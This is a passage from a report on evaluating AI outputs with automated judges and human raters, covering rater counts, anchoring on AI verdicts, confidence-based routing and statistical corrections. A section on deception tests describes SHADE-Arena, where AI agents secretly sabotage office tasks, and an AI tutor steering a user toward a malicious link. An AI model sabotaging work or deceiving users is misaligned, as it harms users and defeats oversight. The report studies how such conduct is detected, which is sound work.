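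The figure of 1,000 ratings is probably too low. The simulator treats every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items, and a harsh rater scores all of them harshly. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, measuring accuracy against the majority vote took 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

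Comparing models by accuracy required 5,000 ratings on the chatbot safety data and 10,000 on the offensiveness data. The best designs at those budgets had 40 and 100 raters per item, respectively, so the advice to prefer more items over more raters for majority votes doesn't always hold. All these budgets were for detecting a model after the simulation had randomly altered 30% of its responses. Two leading chatbots may differ by much less, in which case the researcher would need more ratings.

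Ten raters isn't a universal minimum either. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can give more repeatable results than collecting fewer ratings on each of more items. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which simulates people marking objects in images, agreement improved little beyond six to eight raters. The three experts in *Judge's Verdict* were probably enough, because they compared answers with a reference and agreed closely. EuroExec's averages are fairly reliable, but only two specialists rated each answer, so its ratings of any one answer are a weak standard for testing a judge.

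### Raters who see the machine's verdict first

To save time, an organisation may show raters an AI verdict and ask them to approve or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a version of this with 410 paid online workers. In the main task, they labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

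Workers who saw suggestions took an average of 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided workers, though some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

Workers also chose more of GPT-4's labels when they could see them. The majority chose 40% of those labels when unaided and 81% to 87% when the labels were on the screen. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

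Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama scored much higher when their labels were compared with those of workers who had seen them than with those of unaided workers. The score was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for finding the right labels and penalises it for adding wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen them. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

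The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. The themes are open to interpretation, and the suggestions may have helped workers notice things that unaided workers overlooked. Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they probably hadn't stopped reading. Experts might have resisted the suggestions more than these workers did. But even if the assisted labels were better, they partly reflected GPT-4's own judgments, so they couldn't be used to test GPT-4 independently.

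Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, makes the same objection to having people correct an automated judge's scores. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts wrong. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time and hasn't seen the verdicts will agree with the judge on about 74 of them. A second reviewer starts from the judge's verdicts, accepts all the correct ones and overturns half of the wrong ones, so she agrees with the judge on 90. Both reviewers get about 90 verdicts right, but the second reviewer's ten mistakes are all the judge's own, so her labels make the judge look 90% accurate when it is 80% accurate. If a developer then uses her labels to improve the judge, those ten mistakes will count as correct examples.

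Having people rate first avoids this, but Dietz points out that it is slow and that people struggle to sum up a long answer in one score. They also change their criteria as they see more examples. Dietz is working on an alternative in which experts decide which facts an answer should contain and a model looks for them. This makes better use of the experts' time, but as with any rubric, facts that no expert lists will go unchecked. A simpler precaution is to record each rater's verdict before showing them the judge's, and to use only that first verdict to test the judge. AI assistance may still make the final verdict more accurate, and experiments in fact-checking have tested whether it does.

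### Raters who use AI without being asked

Hiding the judge's verdict from raters doesn't help if they consult a chatbot themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do small tasks for pay, took the same five-minute survey. Its detection methods flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk as using a language model. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Both groups had approval rates above 98% for their past work, so selecting raters with high approval rates does little to prevent chatbot use.

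These people were answering a survey, and people who rate AI output may behave differently. The Prolific figure also represents only four people, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Morabito and colleagues, who also recruited on Prolific, hid buttons on their pages that only automated software would find and reviewed every submission by hand. They removed and replaced ten participants in a study of 162. Such checks can catch software that fills in a form but may miss a rater who reads a chatbot's opinion on a phone and types it in.

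If raters use a chatbot built on the same model as the judge, the researcher is partly comparing the judge with itself. Agreement will be high, and the researcher may take it as proof that the judge is good.

### Raters who know which model they are rating

A model's reputation can also affect its ratings. In the main experiment of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, each participant read a page about the abilities of the model they were about to use, which was one of six GPT or Claude models. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent acronyms.

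In a study by Morabito and colleagues, participants who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, not on how it was described. Changes in their opinions followed whether the model had met their expectations and had no clear relation to how good their work was.

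The lasting effect of the description is the stronger finding. The lack of a link between opinions and quality is less certain, because GPT-5 scored the quality, and its scores matched human ones only weakly. Random error in its scores could have hidden a real link. But the scores weren't pure noise, since they did separate the stronger models from the weaker ones.

Morabito and colleagues argue that public leaderboards based on user votes have the same problem. Their argument is less convincing for Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names, although they note that anonymity fails if people can recognise a model from its output. A well-known model's reputation could bias most raters in the same direction, and adding raters won't remove that bias. The best remedy is to hide the model's name, as EuroExec did. For customers who already know which product they are using, Morabito and colleagues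 suggest measuring their expectations and adjusting for them.

### Mistakes in expert answer keys

Expertise doesn't guarantee a correct reference label, even where each question has a definite answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, an update to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid and promised a full human review. On 12 June it released a new version that, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

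According to a breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Not all of these had a wrong answer in the key, since Epoch also changed the wording of problems. The error rate was slightly lower in the hardest tier (38%) than in the rest (43%), but Epoch removed 14% of the problems in that tier and fewer than 2% of the others, possibly because the hardest problems were also the hardest to repair.

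Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that models' scores rose after the corrections while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version had probably marked some correct answers wrong. An error in the answer key denies credit to every model that solves the problem, so it can lower all the scores without changing the order much. The old scores would have been nearly as good for identifying the best model, but they would have led researchers to underestimate how much mathematics the models could do.

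A wrong answer key also distorts tests of automated judges, because it marks down a judge that works out the right answer and gives a perfect score to one that copies the key. When a capable judge disagrees with the reference label, it is worth checking the label before counting the disagreement as an error.

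## When does combining human and automated verdicts beat either alone?

People and an automated judge can be more accurate together than either is alone if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose verdict to use. Suppose the judge assesses 88 out of 100 answers correctly, raters assess 81 correctly, and the raters are right on 5 of the 12 answers that the judge gets wrong. Choosing the correct verdict whenever the two disagree would raise the judge's score from 88 to 93, but always using the raters' verdict would lower it to 81.

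When humans and an automated judge together outperform either alone, researchers call it complementarity, and they have mostly pursued it in two ways. Confidence-based routing leaves most items to the judge and sends those with low-confidence verdicts to people. Rater assistance gives people AI-produced evidence, critiques or verdicts while they rate. An organisation can do both by assisting people with the items it routes to them.

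### How confidence-based routing works

Routing treats variation in a judge's verdicts between runs as a sign of doubt. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the judge many times on the same item.
2. Take the most common verdict.
3. Work out what share of the runs gave that verdict, and treat this share as the judge's confidence.
4. Accept the verdict if the confidence is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, send the item to several people and use their majority verdict.

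Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.62 and the judge runs 33 times on each sentence. If 30 runs label a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.91 and the verdict stands. If only 19 do, the confidence is 0.58 and the sentence goes to human reviewers.

Whether this helps depends on how people do on the items they receive:

gain over the judge = share of items routed × (people's accuracy on those items − judge's accuracy on those items)

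When an organisation sends human raters only the items on which an automated judge has low confidence, the raters' accuracy on other items doesn't matter. Raters who are less accurate than the judge overall can therefore still improve the result. But low confidence alone doesn't justify sending an item to people. If they find these items as hard as the judge does, the organisation pays for human ratings and gains nothing.

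### A small gain in fact-checking

The clearest success comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels by majority vote.

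Jain and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. They also recruited 475 people on Prolific, who could search the web, and used about 5.5 human ratings per sentence.

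The judge was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority verdict 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7% for the raters). With a threshold of 0.62, people took over 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set. On those sentences, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. That 10.8-point advantage on 14.6% of the set raises the hybrid's accuracy about 1.6 points above the judge's, to 89.3%.

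That amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. The same figures imply that the judge was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the raters on about 82%, so sending those to the raters too would have made the result much worse.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, which inflates it somewhat. Combining human and automated verdicts beat the judge alone at a range of thresholds, so the gain probably doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62, but it could be smaller on new sentences. The judge is also old. A better one would leave fewer errors for people to correct, and adding human verdicts would still help only if people did better than the judge where its verdicts were uncertain.

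### Evidence helped, but verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the judge's output could help people with the sentences that were difficult for the judge, even though it had done worse than the raters on them. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the judge's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts or confidence.

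Showing raters the search results and quotations without any conclusion was the only kind of help that made them significantly more accurate overall. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 routed sentences.

| What raters saw | When the judge was right | When the judge was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
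| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Raters who saw the judge's verdicts and reasoning did best when the judge was right, but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing only the verdict also lowered accuracy when the judge was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant.

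This is probably because the judge could find useful pages even when its verdict was wrong. Raters who see only the quotations have to read them and decide for themselves. Adding a verdict and a plausible argument for it means they can skip that work, and the verdict was wrong on 40% of these sentences.

So the best kind of help depends on how often the AI judge is right. If the accuracy rates in the first two columns stayed the same, showing the verdicts would beat showing only evidence once the judge was right more than about 74% of the time. An interface that tests well on ordinary items could be the wrong one for the difficult items that routing sends to people.

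Raters relied too much on the AI's output even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead them. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. People who saw the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning still did worse on the items it got wrong than people who worked unaided for the same bonus.

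Raters may not learn from the AI's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-written labels on tables of emissions data, and the AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they treated the next seven. People with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected.

Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, showing raters one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Raters didn't over-rely on these arguments, but the arguments didn't help them either, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. This was a rather unfair test of debate because the model had no training in arguing both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as in any other group.

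In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what remarks revealed about their speakers, and saw the model's answers only after giving their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several cases, the model had identified something the annotators missed. For example, it labelled the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. These are individual examples, so they don't show how much the design improves accuracy.

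### Practice makes the help less useful

Jain and colleagues reached their highest figure, 91.3%, by combining routing with evidence-assisted raters. They showed quotations and search results to 264 people and collected about six ratings per sentence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 routed sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided raters in the first experiment.

Routing to practised raters without any assistance gave 90.3%, so half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% appeared without showing anyone evidence. People from earlier rounds could join this one, and they had become better at the task. In a later round, unaided individual raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1% at the start.

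In the same later round, evidence raised the hybrid score only to 90.5%, which is no real difference. Showing raters the judge's full output with its confidence lowered their individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters had perhaps learned to find good sources themselves, so the quotations saved them little work, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Weaker raters may also have dropped out by then. In either case, a platform that finds a helpful form of assistance has to keep testing it against unaided raters.

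### When people struggle with the same questions

Later experiments on other tasks are much less encouraging. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine existing tests covering expert knowledge, factual questions, reading long texts, logic puzzles and spotting deceptive AI systems. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and at least three people on Prolific each answered it once. The researchers dropped one test because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right, used 40% of the remaining items to set thresholds and measured the results on the other 952.

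GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those 952 items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best hybrid reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini, or about four items. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. Three of the four extra correct answers came from a test of factual questions that people could look up, where the hybrid scored 88.3% and GPT-5-mini 86.7%. Jain and colleagues found the same 1.6-point gain in fact-checking, but three items are too few to confirm much.

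People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored about 78%. No real rule would reach that score, because an organisation doesn't know in advance which items make up that 8.9%.

Xu and colleagues blame both this small overlap and the AI's uninformative confidence scores, but outside the deception tests the overlap looks like the more serious problem. The AI was right on 37.7% of the 122 test items where its confidence was lowest, far below its usual 68.9%, so low confidence did pick out items it was likely to get wrong. But the human majority did slightly worse on those items, at 35.2%, whereas people in DeepMind's experiment beat the judge by almost 11 points on the routed sentences.

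The raters were not experts, and some of the questions came from graduate-level science. Specialists might have done much better on the routed items, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### When confidence carries no information

On the deception tests, the confidence scores were useless for telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Researchers often describe such scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. GPT-5-mini's AUROC was about 0.5 on all three deception tests, with every method of measuring confidence that Xu and colleagues tried.

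A judge's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which items people should check. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the items where its confidence is 80%. A judge that gave every item 80% confidence and was right on 80% of them would meet that standard perfectly, but its scores would give no reason to check one item over another. Statistical adjustment can correct scores that are consistently too high, but it can't make uninformative scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

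SHADE-Arena, one of the deception tests, consists of records of AI agents doing office tasks, with some agents secretly sabotaging the work. Raters judged whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. On 60% of the records, either the people or the AI rater was right, but not both, which Xu and colleagues see as a great opportunity for combining their verdicts. People noticed things that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI rater noticed actions that departed from the instructions, such as payments of the wrong amount.

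That reading is probably too optimistic. About two thirds of the records were labelled deceptive, so calling every agent suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the AI and 42.2% for the human majority. The reference labels are also doubtful, because they depended on whether the sabotage succeeded. An agent that tried to sabotage a task and failed could count as honest, and a rater who noticed the attempt would then be marked wrong.

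A newer and larger experiment gives better evidence that the main obstacle can be finding the right items to route to people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. They chose tests on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that there would be plenty of errors to correct. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and the unaided human majority on 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so routing exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

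In practice, routing produced no gain on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure, adjustment method and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the hybrid was on average 0.3 points worse than the better of its two sources. Some combinations gained, but usually by much less than they would have with perfect routing.

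In this case, the models' stated confidence helped predict whether their answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But a routing rule has to find items that the AI gets wrong and people get right, and low confidence only helps identify the ones the AI gets wrong. People were wrong and Sonnet was right on 15.5% of all items, and each of these that a rule sends to people cancels out the gain from one it routes correctly.

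### Assistance on harder tasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping raters on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. One was to show raters the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, which raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

About two thirds of the benefit came from items where the AI's main answer was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items and by 5.3 points on the ones the AI got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which seems too strong, because people did no worse on the AI's mistakes with assistance than without it. But the assistance mostly moved people towards the AI's answers, which is a poor way to correct the AI. The benefit is also smaller for majority verdicts, which were right 35.2% of the time without assistance and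 38.5% with it.

Shi and colleagues found clearer harm with a similar method. They showed people three candidate answers in random order and hid how the AI had ranked them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but this hid a large drop in how often people corrected Sonnet's errors. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the human majority's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

Some of that fall may reflect bad advice rather than how people used it. On one factual test, where accuracy was 26.3 points lower with assistance, the assistant couldn't search the web, though the version of Sonnet that Shi and colleagues scored could. They also didn't randomly assign people to the different kinds of assistance, so they don't claim that assistance caused the changes. Accuracy didn't always fall with assistance, and it rose by more than 30 points on a test of when it is fair to treat groups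 differently.

Xu and colleagues' second method broke each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks and answered them, with people helping on those where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined the answers into a final verdict. This suits a question such as who joined a committee in the year of two other events, because a person can look up each fact separately. On 20 factual questions, the method was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI.

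The hybrid method got all 17 deception items in this part of the test wrong, although GPT-5-mini alone had been right on most of them. In one conversation, an AI tutor helped a user with gardening while trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so neither the AI nor the rater considered it.

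Seventeen items is a small sample, and a prompt telling the model to break down the evaluation instead of the conversation might fix this fault. But the method has a more general weakness, which is that people see only the parts of a problem that the AI separates out and has low confidence in. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini sometimes answered every subtask with high confidence, sent none to people and got the final answer wrong.

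### Routing to another model instead of a person

Routing can also send uncertain items to a slower, more expensive model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted the confident verdicts of Jev, the fast classifier described earlier, and sent the rest to a model that reasons before it answers. Unlike DeepMind's experiment, theirs fixed the confidence threshold in advance. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 and cost 41% as much. On two further sets of work, it was exactly as accurate as GPT-6. It did less well on prose without a reference answer and on pairs designed to mislead the judge through style.

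Routing items from one judge to a stronger one works only if the first judge is good. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested this with a small judge, Kev-4B, and stronger models. On one test, the combination came within a point of Claude Opus, but only by sending Opus 80% of the items. On another, it sent 67% and was still five points short. On the MT-Bench comparisons, Kev-4B was already almost as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, so the best policy was to send nothing on.

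A stronger model is more likely than a lay rater to beat the first judge on difficult items, but it is also more likely to repeat the first judge's mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured error overlap on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two sources fail on the same items. It was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People therefore had more to add than a second model did, but there was no reliable way to tell when to use their answers.

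### Predicting the vote before people cast it

Arena, the company that runs the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, needs days to collect enough votes from visitors to rank a new model. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which predicts the ranking in under an hour. Arena labels these scores as predictions on the leaderboard and updates them once it has enough human votes.

AutoEval uses a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of past votes to score how much people are likely to prefer an answer. To evaluate a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both answers to each prompt. It then turns the difference between the two scores into a fraction of a vote. If the new model's answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the usual formula gives the new model 73% of the vote. Finally, AutoEval combines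 these predicted votes with the human votes for all the other models and calculates the ranking in the normal way.

Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to predict the scores of models released later. The test was fair because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on those models. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was above 0.98, which shows that AutoEval gets the general order right and that developers can use it to choose which of many candidates are worth a full human evaluation.

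AutoEval could misplace individual models and still have a high Spearman correlation, a common measure of how closely two rankings agree. With 40 models, the correlation would be 0.996 even if AutoEval swapped every pair of neighbours (first with second, third with fourth, and so on). It would be 0.98 if AutoEval put one model 14 places too high and kept the others in order. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, warned that Spearman correlation can be unreliable for comparing leaderboards because it ignores how uncertain each ranking is.

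In Arena's other results, most predicted scores fell within the margin of error of the human ones, so large misplacements were probably rare. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. These are fairly fine distinctions, because a 10-point lead on the Elo-style scale that such leaderboards normally use means winning only about 51.4% of votes. Within 5 points, even human votes are too imprecise to separate two models.

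The correlation also is not evidence of validity, because the reward model learns any preference that visitors have for confident answers over correct ones. Arena reports that people's preferences change over time and that differences between models are becoming subtler, so even after a good result in one test, the reward model needs recent human votes to stay accurate.

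## How many human ratings can an automated judge save?

To rank its models, Arena needs a good estimate of how often people prefer each one, not the right verdict on every pair of answers. A company that wants to know its chatbot's pass rate also needs only a reliable average, which it can get from an unreliable judge if it knows how far off the judge is on average. To find out, it has people rate an audit sample, a random subset of the outputs. The judge saves work if this sample can be smaller than the one people would have to rate without a judge.

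### Why the raw pass rate misleads

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's answers. The true pass rate depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

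true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity 70%, the corrected rate is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 answers, 769 are good and 231 are bad. The judge passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, for a total of 800. If the specificity is only 60%, the corrected rate is about 73%.

The raw score can be too high or too low, depending on the system. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above. This makes systems look more alike than they are, so a true lead of 10 points shows up as 6.

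The judge in EuroExec instead widened the gap between the best and worst models on the checklist, from 24 points to 34. No judge with fixed sensitivity and specificity can do that, so its error rates must have differed between models. A correction estimated on one system may therefore be wrong for another.

A judge can even rank systems in reverse order of accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. The systems then differ only in how many of the remaining questions they answer correctly, and the judge marks each of those correct answers as an error, so the best system ranks last.

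Real systems don't fit this pattern exactly, but Llama 3 70B scrambled the order of ten leading models when it marked them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, even though it was 79% accurate itself. In another of the researchers' tests, a judge that was right only 60% of the time kept the order almost intact because its mistakes were random. Random mistakes affect every system in much the same way, but a judge that shares mistakes with the systems it marks penalises those that avoid them.

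### Correcting the average with an audit sample

Prediction-powered inference is a more flexible correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average over a large set of outputs and adds the average gap between people and the judge in the audit sample:

estimate = judge's average + average of (human score − judge's score)

For example, a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People and the judge also rate another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source:

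| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 150 | 8 | 158 |
| People: fail | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

People passed 79% of the audit sample and the judge passed 82%, so the gap is −3 points and the estimate is 77%. The human ratings alone would have given 79%. The estimate is lower because the judge passed a slightly larger share of the audit sample than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many good answers.

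The confidence interval depends on how much the gap varies. The gap is −1 on 14 answers, +1 on 8 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 22/200 − 0.03², or about 0.109. Dividing this by 200 and adding the small variance of the judge's average (0.16 / 10,000) gives the variance of the estimate, 0.00056. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.4 points, and 1.96 times that is 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 72.4% to 81.6%.

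The company can do slightly better by giving the judge less weight. The same estimate can be written as the human average plus an adjustment for how typical the audit sample looks:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average overall − judge's average in the audit sample)

A weight of 1 gives the 77% above, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the human ratings. The best weight is roughly the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. Here it is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 77.6%. The table compares the methods on the same data.

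| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | ±0.8 points, ignoring its bias |
| 200 human ratings alone | 79.0% | ±5.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 75.8% | ±7.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 77.0% | ±4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 77.6% | ±4.3 points |

The judge alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin covers only chance variation in which answers it scored. The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise here than using the human ratings alone. It divides by 0.62, which magnifies any error in the two rates, and the audit sample contains only 42 bad answers for estimating specificity. It also uses the human ratings only to measure the judge, although they are direct evidence of the pass rate. With the best weight, prediction-powered inference makes the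 200 human ratings as informative as about 344 without a judge.

### Agreement is a poor guide to savings

With unlimited judge scores and the best weight on them, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times its value without a judge, where r is the correlation between human and judge scores. One human rating is then worth 1 / (1 − r²) ratings without a judge. That is about 1.3 ratings at a correlation of 0.5, 2.0 at 0.7 and 5.3 at 0.9.

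High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. In the worked example, the judge and the raters agreed on 89% of answers, but the correlation was only 0.65. The physician and judge in this report's first example of kappa agreed on 84% of answers with a correlation of 0.11, so adding the judge would make each of that physician's ratings worth only about 1.01 ratings without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, there are cases where the judge saves no human ratings.

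On open-ended work, an automated judge can save very few human ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.301 with human scores. At that correlation, adding the automated scores would make each human rating as informative as 1.1 human ratings alone.

### The factor-of-two bound

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues is that a judge no more accurate than the system it judges can at best halve the number of reference labels needed, however many outputs it scores. The judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with the reference labels, and the system's accuracy is its true pass rate. The bound applies if the judge's accuracy is at least 50%. The theorem also assumes that every score is pass or fail, that the audit sample is random, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated samples.

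The proof first shows that no unbiased method using only these scores can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight, so one human rating combined with the judge's scores is equivalent to at most 1 / (1 − r²) human ratings alone. It then shows that r² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the system.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 10 are bad. A judge no more accurate than the system makes at least 10 mistakes. If it passed every answer, it would make exactly 10 mistakes, but its verdicts would carry no information. The most useful judge with 10 mistakes catches all 10 bad answers and wrongly fails 10 good ones, so only half the answers it fails are bad. Its r² is 0.44, so each human rating is worth 1.8 ratings without the judge.

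The limit is lower for weaker systems. A step in the proof implies that it is twice the system's pass rate, so for a system that passes 70% of the time, the judge can make each human rating worth at most 1.4 ratings. The limit approaches 2 only as the pass rate approaches 100%. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict can help, but prediction-powered inference still provably can't exceed a factor of two under a similar condition.

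With a random audit sample and unlimited judge scores, the sensitivity and specificity correction has (1 − r²) / r² times the variance of the human average, so it helps only if r² is above 0.5. By the theorem, r² is never above 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the system, so the correction doesn't help in that case.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving for various pairs of judge and system on MMLU and on the MT-Bench comparisons. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how accurate the judge is relative to the system. A better judge helps with existing systems, but the advantage disappears once the systems under test match its accuracy.

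### What escapes the bound

A judge can save more human ratings if it is better at judging than the system is at the task. The limit rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. A judge is most likely to be better in this way when judging is easier than answering, for instance because it has a reference answer.

The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, which had official answers to the legal questions, disagreed with people on 11.7% of answers, while people rated 28% of the system's answers as failures. At those rates, a human rating could be worth at most about 4.8 ratings. The published disagreement rates imply an r² of 0.57, so a human rating was actually worth about 2.3, which is still a useful saving.

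A judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates may still be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues looked for this in MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the possible saving was below a factor of two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two in six subjects with one judge and in one subject with the other.

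The theorem doesn't cover biased estimates either. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in return for less random error. Their method estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together by finding the values that best fit all the human and judge scores. It restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the audit sample. This stops a handful of unusual ratings from producing an absurd result, but it introduces bias if the true rates are outside the range.

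The method reduced mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, by up to about 9%. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. A 30% reduction is equivalent to collecting roughly 40% more human ratings. The gains were largest when there were few human ratings. A company that has to defend its figures to a regulator may still prefer an unbiased method.

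### How large should the audit sample be?

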